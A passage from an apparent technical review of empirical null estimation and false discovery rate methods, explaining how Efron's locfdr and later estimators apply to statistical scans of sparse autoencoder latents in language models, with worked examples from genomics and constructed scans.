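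The truncated likelihood could recover these values from the centre of the histogram. If all informative latents score outside the interval from −2 to 2, about 13,459 latents, or 82.1% of the total, should fall inside it. When σ₀ is 1.4, a null latent falls inside with probability 0.847, so the estimated null proportion is 0.821/0.847 = 0.97, which is correct. An analyst who assumed N(0,1) would divide by 0.954 instead, get 0.86, and mistake the extra spread for 2,300 informative latents when there are only about 490.

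### The price of estimating the null

Estimating the null makes the fdr estimate less precise. In Efron's simulations of the kind described above, with 1,500 scores, the standard error of log fdr at z = 2.5 was 0.09 with the theoretical null and 0.16 with the empirical one. At z = 3 it was 0.08 and 0.25, respectively. The usual cutoff of fdr = 0.2 lies between these two scores, so the standard error there is two to three times as large with the empirical null as with the theoretical one. At z = 3, the estimated fdr of 0.12 is accurate to about 0.01 with the theoretical null and about 0.03 with the empirical one.

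Nearly all of the loss comes from δ₀ and σ₀. Knowing p₀ and f exactly would reduce the standard error by less than 1%. This is because the effect of a small error in σ₀ grows quickly in the tail. When the null is close to N(0,1), a small error e in σ₀ changes log f₀(z) by about (z² − 1)e. The multiplier is 8 at z = 3, so an error of 0.03 changes the fdr there by about 24%, and it rises to 15 at z = 4.

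In the constructed scan, estimating the null standard deviation as 1.35 instead of 1.4 would lower the expected number of null latents beyond ±4 from 68 to 48, and estimating it as 1.45 would raise the number to 92. The estimated share of false discoveries could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 46%. Setting p₀ to 1 instead of 0.97 would add only two latents to the expected number.

These errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N if the scores are independent, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents would give much more precise estimates than 1,500 genes. Latents that fire together carry less information than the same number of independent latents. For the drug data, Efron dealt with dependence by resampling patients, recomputing all 444 z-values each time and refitting the null. This gave standard errors of 0.09 for δ₀ and 0.08 for σ₀. Resampling prompts would work the same way in a feature scan, as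 long as the prompts are independent.

### Fourier estimates of the same normal null

A larger scan reduces random error, but it does not remove the bias from informative features that score near 0. Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, prove that a different estimator can remove it under certain conditions. They still assume a normal null, but estimate it from the empirical characteristic function

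φₙ(t) = average of exp(itzⱼ) over all the scores

where i is the square root of −1. This function breaks the distribution of scores into waves of different frequencies t. The contribution of N(δ₀, σ₀²) has magnitude p₀exp(−σ₀²t²/2). Scores that are more spread out contribute less at high frequencies. If informative scores are more spread out than null ones, what remains at a high enough frequency comes almost entirely from the null. Its rate of decay then gives the variance:

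σ₀² = −(d/dt |φₙ(t)|) / (t × |φₙ(t)|)

If the frequency is too high, sampling noise obscures the signal. Jin and Cai recommend the frequency at which the magnitude has fallen to n^(−0.1), or about 0.40 for 10,000 scores.

They tested this on simulated data in which 10% of the scores were informative. With 10,000 scores, the typical error in σ₀ was 0.030 for Efron's method and 0.009 for theirs. With 640,000 scores, Efron's error was still 0.029, but theirs had fallen to 0.002. Their method requires that fewer than half of the features be informative and that the informative scores have a standard deviation of at least σ₀. If the informative features all have the same effect, their scores are no more spread out than null ones, and the estimate of δ₀ can stay biased.

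On the HIV data, the Fourier method gave a σ₀ of 0.77, while Efron's software gave 0.74. This small difference cut the number of discoveries from 80 to 59 at a target false discovery rate of 5%. On the BRCA data, the Fourier σ₀ was 1.53, and the first discoveries appeared only when Jin and Cai allowed a rate of 91% or more. This effectively agrees with Efron's finding of no discoveries.

### Why a good fit at the centre can miss the tail

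All of these methods use the centre of the histogram to predict the null distribution's tail, where the discoveries are. They can do this because they assume the null is normal, so its mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve. If the true null has another shape, the prediction can fail even when the central fit looks perfect.

Another constructed example has 16,384 latents, 97% of them null. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 for nine in ten null latents and 2 for the rest. The curvature at the peak gives a σ₀ of 1.02, because the wider group is thinly spread and adds little to the centre. N(0, 1.02²) predicts 1.4 null latents beyond ±4, but the true expected number is 73, nearly all from the wider group. This discrepancy would be almost impossible to detect from a plot of the central scores.

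A more flexible curve can fit the central scores well and still be wrong in the tail. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction*, point out that a likelihood restricted to central scores depends only on the curve's shape there, so two curves can fit equally well and put very different amounts of probability in the tail. In one of their examples, a flexible curve fitted this way reproduced both peaks of a two-peaked null but added a third in the right tail, higher than either real peak, so an analyst using that curve would dismiss real discoveries as chance.

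### Nulls with other shapes

The simplest departure from a normal null is the split normal, which has a different width on each side of its peak. *locfdr example*, a guide to Efron's package, lists it as an option alongside the two standard fits. The split normal can fit a lopsided null, but each half still has a normal tail.

Some scores, such as chi-squared statistics, cannot have a normal null because they are never negative. *Empirical Null and False Discovery Rate Inference for Exponential Families* (Schwartzman, 2008) extends central matching to any exponential family, including the normal, gamma, beta, binomial and Poisson distributions. The logarithm of each of these densities is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant, so Poisson regression can fit the null directly to the histogram bars around the peak, without first fitting a smooth curve to all the scores.

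In a study of obesity with 95,810 genetic variants, the theoretical null was chi-squared with 4 degrees of freedom, while the fitted null had 4.27 degrees of freedom and a scaling factor of 0.95. Schwartzman also found that the resulting FDR estimates tend to be too low in the far tails, where there are few scores. In a feature scan, this would make the features at the top of the shortlist look less likely to be false discoveries than they are.

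Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, avoid fitting a curve. They object that real nulls often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and that small errors in δ₀ and σ₀ can badly damage the FDR analysis. Their method, SENS, creates a matching null score for every feature. Applied to a scan, it would work like this:

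1. Split the prompts in each class at random into two halves.
2. Compute the difference in mean activation between the classes in each half. Call the two differences d₁ and d₂.
3. Use d₁ + d₂ as the test score and d₁ − d₂ as the calibration score, both divided by the same standard error.

A real effect appears in both halves, so it adds up in the test score and cancels in the calibration score. For a null feature with symmetric noise, the two scores are interchangeable. The calibration scores therefore show how often the test scores of null features reach any given threshold. Tian and colleagues prove that the resulting procedure controls the FDR in finite samples.

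SAE latents do not fit the symmetry condition well because they are zero on most prompts and positive on the rest. SENS also addresses a narrower problem than Efron's null. If prompts that show the behaviour happen to be longer, a latent that responds to length will differ between the classes in both halves. The difference cancels in the calibration score, so the latent can be counted as a discovery. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some of the shifts that concerned Efron unresolved.

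### TRAIL

Kim and colleagues' own method, TRAIL, fits a flexible curve but rebuilds the tail in stages. The curve is a normal density multiplied by a polynomial:

f₀(z) = φ(z) × [1 + w₁ψ₁(z) + … + wₖψₖ(z)]

The ψⱼ are Hermite polynomials, a standard set of building blocks for curves of this kind. With enough terms, the null can be skewed or have several peaks. The method looks for high scores only, and proceeds as follows:

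1. Set aside the highest 15% of the scores, which may include informative features.
2. Replace them with simulated scores from the upper tail of a provisional null, and refit the curve to the real and simulated scores together.
3. Keep the simulated scores closest to the cutoff, redraw the ones further out from the new curve, and refit. Continue outwards until the tail is complete.
4. Repeat the process with different numbers of polynomial terms and different centres for the normal density. Choose the version that fits best after a penalty for extra terms.
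5. Compute p-values for the original scores from the chosen curve, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg.

Keeping part of the simulated tail at each stage is meant to stop errors near the cutoff from feeding back into every later fit.

Kim and colleagues compared TRAIL with locfdr, the theoretical null and other methods on simulated datasets of 500 null and 50 informative scores, with a target FDR of 10%. Each null score followed N(0,1) on its own, but because the scores were correlated, the null scores in any one dataset had a different overall shape. They tested six types of correlation, with 200 datasets for each setting.

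Under two ordinary patterns of correlation, every method kept the FDR below the 10% target. But when the null had a sharp central spike on a broad base, locfdr exceeded it. In the most extreme cases, more than 10% of the entries were false in almost every shortlist locfdr produced, compared with fewer than a quarter of TRAIL's shortlists. The theoretical null also stayed below the target here, so locfdr's estimated null did worse than the theoretical one, probably because a normal curve fitted to the spike is too narrow for the base. When the null was skewed towards high scores, locfdr exceeded the target again, and TRAIL exceeded it slightly.

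Locfdr had more power than TRAIL to detect informative features under strong uniform correlation, where it also met the FDR target, and when the nulls were skewed towards low scores.

The paper also applies the methods to 48 studies of coronary artery disease, each with up to 214 genetic variants. At a 10% target, TRAIL averaged 2.35 discoveries per study, compared with 0.38 for locfdr and 5.75 for the theoretical null. Nobody knows which of these discoveries are real. The variants were also a poor test of any empirical null, because earlier research had selected them for their association with the disease, so the zero assumption may not hold.

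The simulations are encouraging for feature scans, but they are small compared with a typical SAE, which has tens of thousands of latents. Researchers also often want low scores as well as high ones, which would require rebuilding both tails. The 15% cutoff is a matter of judgement, and Kim and colleagues' proofs do not cover the automatic choice of curve in step 4.

### Use on language-model features

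A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that fits a null of this kind to the scores of language-model features. The closest studies get their nulls in other ways. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trains four SAEs on two small Pythia models, with 6,144 or 8,192 latents each, and compares the latents with four null controls. One control is the latent with the lowest non-zero firing rate. Between 605 and 1,453 latents per SAE passed this comparison. A handful of controls can show that a latent beats a particular alternative, but they provide little evidence about how often null latents reach a z-value of 4.

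Generating Enkhbayar's knockoff decoys requires an estimate of how all the latents vary together. This is impractical with tens of thousands of latents and fewer texts, so the method first discards all but the most active latents. Efron's null requires only one z-value per latent, so it could use every latent that fires often enough to have a meaningful score.

Guo and colleagues scored enough latents per model to run locfdr, so anyone with their scores could check whether the centre of the histogram matches the normal reference distribution they used.

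## Why central scores spread more or less than theory predicts

A fitted σ₀ of 1.4 shows that N(0,1) is the wrong null for a scan, but it doesn't identify the cause. The cause matters because researchers can remove some causes before fitting a null. Efron discusses four: the scores may not follow the textbook distribution, an unrecorded variable may differ between the two classes, the examples may depend on one another, or the features may depend on one another. Real but tiny effects in most features would also widen the centre.

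The usual check is to shuffle the behaviour labels across examples, recompute every score, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The pooled scores form the permutation null. This check shows when the textbook distribution is wrong, but in its usual form it misses the effects of unrecorded variables, dependent examples and correlated features.

### When the textbook distribution is wrong

The t-test assumes normally distributed activations, but most SAE activations are zero. This hardly matters for a latent that fires often, because averages over many prompts are close to normal, but it can matter a great deal for one that rarely fires.

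Suppose a latent fires on 5 of 1,000 prompts, always with the same strength, and 100 of the 1,000 prompts show the behaviour. If firing is independent of the behaviour, there is a 59% chance that all five prompts fall among the 900 without it. The latent's mean and standard deviation over the other 100 prompts are then both zero, so those prompts add nothing to the standard error, and t is −2.24. Under N(0,1), a score that low has a probability of about 1%. A few thousand such latents would produce a large spike in the left half of the histogram.

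Shuffling the labels reproduces the spike, because the five prompts have the same 59% chance of all falling outside a randomly chosen class of 100. Shuffling would also reveal a faulty formula, such as the mismatched standard error that Tahimic and Cheng printed. The simplest remedy is to drop latents that fire on only a few prompts. Pooling the standard error over both classes also helps, and would give a score of −0.75 here.

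In Efron's data, this cause explains very little. The gene measurements in the BRCA study were clearly skewed, but the permutation null was close to N(0,1). The real scores were wider, with a σ₀ of 1.58. For the HIV drug data, Efron randomly re-paired the patients' drug histories with their mutations. Apart from a spike near 0.3, the resulting scores followed N(0, 0.965²). The real scores had a central peak at −0.35 with a width of 1.20, so the permutation null fitted them even worse than N(0,1) did.

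### Prompt sets that differ in more than the behaviour

The patients in these studies also differed in age, general health and years since infection. Efron calls such variables unobserved covariates, and they can affect thousands of measurements at once. In a feature scan, the length, topic and format of the prompts can likewise affect many features at once.

Efron's 2004 model shows what this does to the scores. In the terms of a feature scan, the activation of latent i on prompt j is

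xᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ + βᵢ/2 if the prompt shows the behaviour

xᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ − βᵢ/2 if it does not

The noise uᵢⱼ follows N(0,1). The shift βᵢ is the effect of the covariate on latent i and follows N(0, σβ²) across latents. No latent has any link to the behaviour itself.

With n prompts in each class, noise gives the difference between the class means a variance of 2/n, and the shift adds σβ². The t-statistic divides by a standard error that reflects only the noise. Its distribution is therefore too wide by a factor of

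√[(2/n + σβ²) / (2/n)] = (1 + nσβ²/2)^½

Shuffling the labels hides the problem because each shuffled class contains about as many prompts with +βᵢ/2 as with −βᵢ/2, so the shifts cancel and the scores return to nearly the standard t distribution. The permutation null applies to labels that are unrelated to any property of the prompts, including length and topic, but the real labels are related to both.

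The factor grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the covariate typically shifts a latent by a tenth of its standard deviation (σβ = 0.1). With 50 prompts per class, the null scores spread 1.12 times as widely as theory predicts. The factor rises to 1.87 with 500 prompts per class and 5.1 with 5,000. A covariate too weak to matter in a study of 50 patients can therefore dominate a scan of several thousand prompts.

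Efron treats βᵢ as part of the signal if it would keep the same value when the study was repeated, and as noise if it would change at random. In a feature scan, however, a repeatable effect may come from a confounder. If harder coding problems have longer descriptions, a fresh sample from the same benchmark will have the same difference in length, and the same latents will score highly again. To find out whether those latents respond to length, a researcher needs prompts in which length and success are uncorrelated.

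Covariates can also move the centre. Suppose a scan records whether a latent fires anywhere in a prompt, and compares 500 prompts of 150 tokens that have the behaviour with 500 prompts of 100 tokens that don't. A latent that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens, regardless of behaviour or prompt length, will fire somewhere in 13.9% of the longer prompts and 9.5% of the shorter ones, which gives an expected z-value of 2.2. The expected z-value is 0.7 for a latent that fires at random on 0.01% of tokens and 5.1 for one that does so on 1%.

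The empirical null can correct for a covariate only if the covariate affects the central scores in the same way as the tails. In Efron's model it does, because the shifts follow one normal distribution across all features. A difference in format might instead have a large effect on a few hundred latents that respond to formatting and no effect on the rest. The centre would still look like N(0,1), and the formatting latents would top the shortlist. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a result of this kind, in which formatting accounted for most of the large differences. Even when the centre widens, dividing every score by the same σ₀ leaves the ranking unchanged, so the latents that the covariate affects most stay at the top.

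Removing the covariate from the comparison is better. If the researcher writes the prompts, each prompt with the behaviour can be paired with one that matches it in length, topic and format. The scan should then use a paired t-test, because the ordinary two-sample test gives null scores with a standard deviation of only 0.71 if the activations within each pair have a correlation of 0.5. If the label depends on the model's own success, the researcher cannot assign it, but can still match prompts on length or difficulty. For known covariates, Efron suggests a separate regression for each gene, with the covariate as an extra predictor. The same regression would work for latents, although it can adjust only for recorded variables.

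### Tokens are not independent examples

Suppose each document has one label, and a scan gives that label to every token in the document and treats the tokens as separate examples. A latent that responds to legal vocabulary will fire on many tokens in a contract and on hardly any in a recipe, so 100 tokens from one contract provide much less information than 100 tokens from different documents.

If a document has m tokens and any two of them have correlation ρ, its mean activation has variance

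(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where s is the standard deviation for a single token. The textbook formula leaves out the bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect. As a constructed example, take 100 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.05:

1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

The null scores have a standard deviation of √5.95, or about 2.4. Among 32,768 null latents, about 3,400 would then exceed a cutoff of z = 3.09, instead of the expected 33.

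Scoring whole documents fixes this problem. The researcher averages each latent's activation over each document and runs the t-test on those averages, with the number of documents as the sample size. The variation between document averages already includes the effect of ρ, so the standard error is correct. If the documents are equally long, the difference between the classes stays the same, and a token-level score of 7.3 becomes a document-level score of about 3.0. Tahimic and Cheng avoided the problem by using only the last token of each prompt, and Carlson avoided it by recording a single 0 or 1 for each text.

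If ρ were the same for every latent, an empirical null would also give a σ₀ of about 2.4, but ρ probably varies between latents. A latent for commas might have a correlation near 0 and a null standard deviation near 1. A latent that follows the topic of a document might have a correlation of 0.2, which would give a null standard deviation of 4.6, so no single σ₀ would fit both latents.

Shuffling labels across tokens misses the problem because it breaks up the documents, so the scores follow N(0,1) again. Shuffling labels across whole documents keeps each document's tokens together and shows the true spread. Similarly, if a researcher makes 50 prompts from one template or samples 20 answers to one problem, the independent unit is the template or the problem.

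Dependence can also arise unintentionally. In the BRCA study, each tumour had its own microarray, the chip that measures gene activity, so the arrays should have been independent. Efron subtracted each gene's average over the eight BRCA2 arrays and correlated the arrays with one another. After this subtraction, independent arrays would have had correlations of about −0.14. Instead, the first four arrays resembled one another, as did the last four, with correlations averaging about 0.07 within these two blocks and −0.30 between them. This dependence reduces the effective sample size and widens the distribution of null scores.

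Dependence between samples is hard to confirm from the measurements alone. In *Row and Column Correlations*, Efron proves that correlation between genes makes samples look correlated even when they are independent. His example is a heart disease study of 20,426 genes in 63 people, with a central width of 1.57. In the 44 healthy people, the genes were so strongly correlated that all 20,426 were only as useful as about 17 independent genes for estimating the correlation between two samples. Even a correlation of 0.805, found between two of the samples, was therefore close to the borderline of statistical significance.

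Stronger evidence came from the order of the arrays. Efron computed the main pattern of variation they shared and found that it was especially strong in arrays 27 to 32. Only 3 of 5,000 random reorderings gave as much clustering. He concluded that the arrays were dependent and that this was enough to explain the wide centre, though there could be other causes. Correlated latents can make prompts look correlated in the same misleading way. But researchers usually know which prompts share a template or source, which is more reliable than a test on the activations.

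### Features that move together

The null scores in a scan can depart from N(0,1) as a group even if the prompts are independent and each null feature's score follows N(0,1) exactly. Efron's *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing* (2007) is about this effect, which occurs because all the features are scored on the same prompts. If the prompts with the behaviour happen to be slightly longer, the scores of all the latents that respond to length shift at once. Pooled over many scans, the null scores would follow N(0,1), but a researcher has only one scan.

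Let α be the standard deviation of the correlations between pairs of z-values, and suppose their average is 0. Efron's approximation for the null variance in a single scan is

σ₀² = 1 + √2·A

where A is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation α. It takes one value per scan, and a negative value makes the null narrower than N(0,1).

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every null score is partly due to one shared factor, such as length:

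zᵢ = ℓᵢU + √(1 − ℓ²) εᵢ

Here U is the chance imbalance in length between the two classes, measured in standard errors, and εᵢ is independent N(0,1) noise. Half the latents have ℓᵢ = ℓ and the other half −ℓ, so the correlations between pairs are ℓ² or −ℓ², and α = ℓ². Within one scan U is fixed, and the variance of the scores across latents is

1 − ℓ² + ℓ²U² = 1 + α(U² − 1)

Over repeated scans, U² − 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation √2, which gives Efron's formula.

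In the BRCA data α was about 0.153, roughly what 10 independent groups of genes would give if genes in the same group had a correlation of 0.5. With that α, perfectly balanced classes (U = 0) would give a σ₀ of 0.92, and an imbalance of two standard errors would give 1.21. In the HIV gene data α was about 0.42, so a moderately negative A could produce the observed σ₀ of 0.75. Covariates and repeated tokens normally widen the null, so a narrow centre suggests correlated features or a standard error that is too large.

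Efron simulated how this affects a shortlist. Each of 1,000 scans had 2,700 null scores, correlated as strongly as in the BRCA data, and 300 informative scores centred on 2.5. He applied Benjamini–Hochberg with the theoretical null and a target of 10%. The false discovery proportion averaged 0.091, almost exactly as the theorem for independent scores predicts. But it averaged 0.03 in the 5% of scans whose central scores were least spread out, and 0.29 in the 5% whose central scores were most spread out.

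The procedure thus met its guarantee on average, but an individual shortlist could still be 29% false. The width of the centre would have revealed this problem, and an empirical null uses that width to adjust the cutoff. The permutation null does not help, even though each shuffle preserves the correlations between features. Each shuffle has its own value of A, some positive and some negative, and pooling the scores averages them out. More elaborate permutation methods can account for the width of each shuffle.

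Accidental imbalances between the classes are the strongest case for the empirical null, because the prompts contain no mistake to fix. Balancing the classes on length would still leave imbalances in everything else that latents respond to.

### How correlated are SAE latents?

A researcher can estimate α for a given scan by correlating the activations of several thousand random pairs of latents within each class. The researcher must then subtract sampling error, because with 500 prompts, even unrelated latents have sample correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.045.

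Sparsity should keep most of these correlations small. Two latents that each fire on 1% of prompts, but never on the same prompt, have a correlation of only −0.01. The obvious exceptions are latents that split one concept between them. Several of Carlson's eleven discoveries in the dissent experiment were near-duplicates about articles, so such groups do occur, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

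Small groups of correlated latents have little effect on the overall spread. If a dictionary consists of G equal groups, with a correlation of ρ within each group and none between groups, α is about ρ/√G. For example, if 32,768 latents form groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, there are about 3,277 groups, α is about 0.009, and σ₀ typically changes by less than 1%. A large effect requires correlations across many latents, as when thousands of them respond to length, language or formality.

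Groups of near-duplicate latents cause a different problem, which the empirical null does not solve. If two null latents have a correlation of 0.9 and one scores 4, the other has an 88% chance of scoring above 3.09. Ten related latents on a shortlist may therefore reflect one chance result rather than ten independent pieces of evidence. Researchers can group such latents before counting discoveries.

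Broad correlations can also change the shape of the null. Kim and colleagues use a model like the one above, but let each feature respond to the shared factors with a different strength. Suppose 80% of null latents do not respond to the topic of a prompt, and the other 20% have ℓ = 0.8. If the classes happen to differ in topic by 2.5 standard errors, the second group's scores will form a hump centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A normal curve fitted around zero would not account for this hump, so some of these null latents could be mistaken for discoveries.

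### Estimating the null scores of one scan

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, explicitly target the distribution of null scores in the scan at hand. They first imagine someone who knows this distribution exactly but doesn't know which features are null. A feature's p-value is then the share of null features that score at least as extremely. They prove that a Benjamini–Hochberg rule based on these p-values keeps the false discovery proportion in that particular scan at or below the target level, under any dependence between features. Any looser cutoff either pushes the proportion above that level or adds no discoveries.

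The theorem makes sense because someone who knew the distribution of the null scores and the number of null features could calculate how many null features fall beyond any cutoff. It is useful because it shows that a good enough estimate of that distribution removes the need to model the correlations between null scores.

Their procedure, eFDP, estimates the distribution without assuming a normal curve. For a feature scan it would work as follows:

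1. Split the prompts in each class at random into at least three parts, and compute a score for every feature in each part. Zheng and colleagues use five parts.
2. Fit a model with two groups of features, null and informative. Each group can have any distribution of scores in each part, but within a group a feature's score in one part must carry no information about its score in another.
3. Use the estimated null distributions to turn each feature's five scores into five p-values, and take their median.
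4. Choose the largest cutoff at which the estimated false discovery proportion is within the target.

The splits replace the zero assumption. Informative features tend to score highly in every part, while a null feature that scores highly in one part should do so in another only by chance. Zheng and colleagues prove that the false discovery proportion ends up at or below the target as the number of features grows, even if features are strongly correlated within each part.

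The simulations used 1,000 genes, 200 of them informative, and 120 people in each of two groups. Over 500 repetitions, eFDP kept the average false discovery proportion close to the 20% target in all six types of data. In two of the six, the groups contained different mixtures of subpopulations, so even null genes differed between the groups, and Benjamini–Hochberg exceeded the target in both.

They also compared breast tumours from 99 patients who responded completely to chemotherapy with tumours from 389 who did not, using the 1,114 most variable genes. At a 10% target, eFDP selected 192 genes and Benjamini–Hochberg selected 487. Nobody knows which genes are informative, but eFDP estimated that 22% are, or about 248. If that is right, at least 49% of the genes Benjamini–Hochberg selected are false positives. Another method in the comparison estimated 39%, which would lower that minimum to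 11%.

In a feature scan, eFDP handles correlation between latents better than it handles covariates. In the simulations with mixed subpopulations, every null gene had the same distribution, so the difference between the groups shifted them all together. Latents respond to length by different amounts, and splitting the prompts does not correct for this, just as it does not in SENS. The model in step 2 will probably classify the latents that respond most strongly to length as informative. Repeated tokens cause the same error if tokens from one document end up in different parts, so the split should keep documents whole.

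The method has practical limits too. Each part has only a fifth of the prompts, which leaves little data on rare latents. The theory assumes that informative features remain a fixed share of the total, and the simulations set that share at 20%, which may be far too high for a scan. The fitting algorithm compares all pairs of features at every step, or about 1.07 billion pairs for 32,768 latents. The theorems concern the proportion in a single scan, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet worked out how much it varies around the target.

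### Finding the cause of a wide centre

An analyst can sometimes narrow down the cause from existing data by elimination. One of Efron's examples compares the test results of advantaged and disadvantaged students at 3,748 California high schools. The scores had a central width of about 1.5, and the theoretical null gave eight times as many significant schools as the empirical null. Correlation between schools was unlikely because of the sampling method. The remaining explanations were unobserved covariates and dependence between students at the same school, but it was impossible to tell from the data which was responsible.

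Interpretability researchers can usually rescore their data or write new prompts, so they can test for causes directly. They can switch the unit of analysis from tokens to documents and refit σ₀, then match the classes on length and format and refit it again. If σ₀ drops a lot at either step, they have found a cause and removed it. Removing it can also change which latents rank highest, which an empirical null with a single σ₀ cannot do. If the centre is still too wide or too narrow after these repairs, correlated features are a likely reason, and an empirical null is a reasonable correction.

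## How many informative features the estimate can tolerate

An empirical null describes the scores at the centre of the histogram. If some of those scores come from informative features, they become part of the fitted null, and similar scores then look unremarkable. A few such features do little harm, but the harm depends on how many there are and where their scores fall.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle the null

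The histogram shows only the total density, f = p₀f₀ + p₁f₁. If f₀ can have any shape, part of f₁ can move into it without changing the total. For any c between 0 and p₁/p₀,

f(z) = p₀[f₀(z) + c f₁(z)] + (p₁ − cp₀) f₁(z)

The bracket, divided by its area, 1 + c, is as good a null density as f₀. Efron therefore calls the two-groups model unidentifiable when f₀ is unspecified. If p₀ is 0.9 and c is 1/18, switching to this null counts half of the informative features as null and raises p₀ to 0.95. The scores stay the same, but a feature that had an fdr of 0.2 now has an fdr of 0.6.

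Requiring a normal null removes much of this freedom, because a normal curve with part of f₁ added to it is usually no longer normal. But this does not determine the null uniquely if f₁ can have any shape. *A nonparametric empirical Bayes framework for large-scale multiple testing* (2011) restricts f₁ by assuming that each informative score is a null score plus an effect drawn from a continuous distribution. Informative scores then have heavier tails than null scores, and the paper proves that only one set of parameters fits the total density. The conditions for Jin and Cai's Fourier method also restrict both groups.

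These theorems concern what could be learned from an unlimited number of scores. For a good estimate from a real scan, informative features should also be rare or score far from zero.

### Efron's 10% limit

Efron assumes that p₀ is at least 0.90, which means that at most 10% of features are informative. He gives 1% and 5% as examples.

Efron also calculated how much informative features could distort the central peak. Suppose every z-value is a true effect plus N(0,1) noise. Null features have an effect of 0, so N(0,1) is the correct null, while informative features can have any effects. The question is which effects would make the peak look widest.

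If half of the informative features have an effect of μ and the other half −μ, the width of the peak is

σ₀ = 1/√(1 − R), where R = μ² / [1 + (p₀/p₁)e^(μ²/2)]

Informative scores distort the estimate most when μ is about 1.5. At smaller values they look like null scores and hardly widen the peak, and at larger values few of them land near the centre. Efron found that one-sided effects can distort the estimate slightly more, and that the worst case again puts all of them at a single value near 1.5. The table gives his limits without the symmetry requirement.

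| Informative features | Largest σ₀ | Largest shift in δ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 0.27 |

For each observed σ₀ in the second column, the table gives the smallest share of informative features that could have produced it under N(0,1). A σ₀ of 1.03 could arise with fewer than 10%, so N(0,1) may well be the right null. The σ₀ of 1.4 in the constructed scan of 16,384 latents would require more than 30%. If that many informative latents are implausible, the null must be wider than N(0,1), for one of the reasons discussed earlier.

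The HIV drug data had a σ₀ of 1.20. For informative drug–mutation pairs alone to explain that width, nearly 30% of the pairs would have to be informative. Efron thought this share far too large and concluded that something else, such as unobserved covariates, had widened the null. The width alone is not decisive evidence, because its standard error was 0.08, and a σ₀ of 1.12, one standard error lower, would require only slightly more than 20%. But the peak was centred at −0.35, which is further from zero than 30% informative pairs could explain.

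Sampling error matters less in larger scans. With 1,500 independent scores, the estimate of σ₀ varies by about 0.03, so an estimate of 1.07 is weak evidence that the 10% limit has been exceeded. With 32,768, it would vary by about 0.006.

Under Efron's assumptions, informative features can never make the peak narrower than N(0,1), so they cannot explain the σ₀ of 0.75 in the HIV gene data.

### The n/log n boundary

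Efron's table relies on informative scores being at least as noisy as null ones. Roquain and Verzelen (2019) drop this assumption in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*. They consider n independent scores, of which k are informative and can follow any distributions. The other scores follow N(θ, σ²), with both parameters unknown.

Their benchmark is an "oracle" that knows θ and σ and applies Benjamini–Hochberg with the correct null. A procedure matches the oracle if two things hold as n grows, even for the least favourable informative scores: its FDR stays within the target, and it almost always finds at least as large a share of the informative features as the oracle does at a very slightly stricter target. Roquain and Verzelen prove that

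- if k is of smaller order than n/log n, a simple procedure matches the oracle;
- if k is of larger order than n/log n, no procedure does.

The simple procedure estimates θ by the median of the scores. It estimates σ by the median distance of the scores from that median, divided by 0.674, the value this distance has under N(0,1). It then applies Benjamini–Hochberg with the fitted null.

The log n factor comes from the tail of the normal curve. Informative features can cause an error of about k/n in the estimate of σ. As calculated earlier, an error e in σ changes the log of the null density at z by about z²e. The largest of n null scores is typically near √(2 log n), so the change there is about 2(k/n) log n, which is negligible only if k is much smaller than n/log n.

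If σ is known and only the centre θ needs estimating, an error e in θ changes the log density at z by about ze, and the boundary for k rises to n/√(log n). A Laplace null has heavier tails, which fall off like exp(−|z|), so an error in its centre changes the density by the same factor at every distance. With such a null, a procedure can match the oracle whenever k is a vanishing fraction of n.

### One histogram with two explanations

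The impossibility half of the theorem uses two sets of features that produce identical histograms. In Roquain and Verzelen's illustration, 20% of the features in each set are informative.

In one version, the null is N(0,1), and all informative scores lie beyond ±1.27. In the other, the null is N(0, 1.70²), and all informative scores lie between −1.27 and 1.27. A feature with a score of 4 has a 0.9% chance of being null in the first version and is certain to be null in the second. The oracle is given the true version, so it makes discoveries in the first and almost never makes any in the second.

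A procedure that uses only the scores must treat the two versions alike. If it reports the high scorers, its discoveries are false in the second version, and if it reports nothing, it misses real discoveries in the first. Beyond the boundary, a procedure must therefore give up either error control or power. Roquain and Verzelen also prove that a procedure that controls the FDR when informative features are common must lose power in some easier scans, where informative features are rare enough for another procedure to match the oracle.

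Efron's zero assumption implies the first version, in which every score near the centre is null. That is usually sensible, since a link to the behaviour should push a feature's score away from zero. The second version requires a group of features whose scores cluster more tightly than null scores do. A feature scan could contain such a group even if its features had no link to the behaviour, as with the comma latents discussed earlier, when tokens were treated as separate examples.

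With 16,384 latents, n/log n is about 1,690, or 10% of the total. This matches Efron's limit only by coincidence. The theorem concerns only rates of growth, and 0.3n/log n and 3n/log n grow at the same rate, so it sets no cutoff for a dictionary of any particular size. It does show that enlarging the dictionary does not help if the share of informative latents stays fixed.

### How fitted nulls behave in simulations

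Roquain and Verzelen also simulated 1,000 scores, of which 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% were informative. They compared the oracle with the median-based procedure and with methods built on Efron's locfdr software.

When the informative effects lay between 2 and 5 in either direction, all the methods came close to the oracle if the share of informative features was small and failed if it was large. The locfdr methods did slightly better than the median-based one. But when half of the informative scores clustered near zero, as in the unfavourable version above, the locfdr methods no longer controlled the FDR. When half of the informative scores came from a distribution with extreme outliers, the locfdr software stopped with an error.

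Correlation within blocks of 20 scores had little effect on the results. A correlation of 0.2 between all the scores favoured the fitted nulls. At informative shares of 3% and 10%, using them identified more informative features than using N(0,1), the null intended as the oracle. N(0,1) is fixed, so it could not adapt to the shift shared by the scores in each simulated scan.

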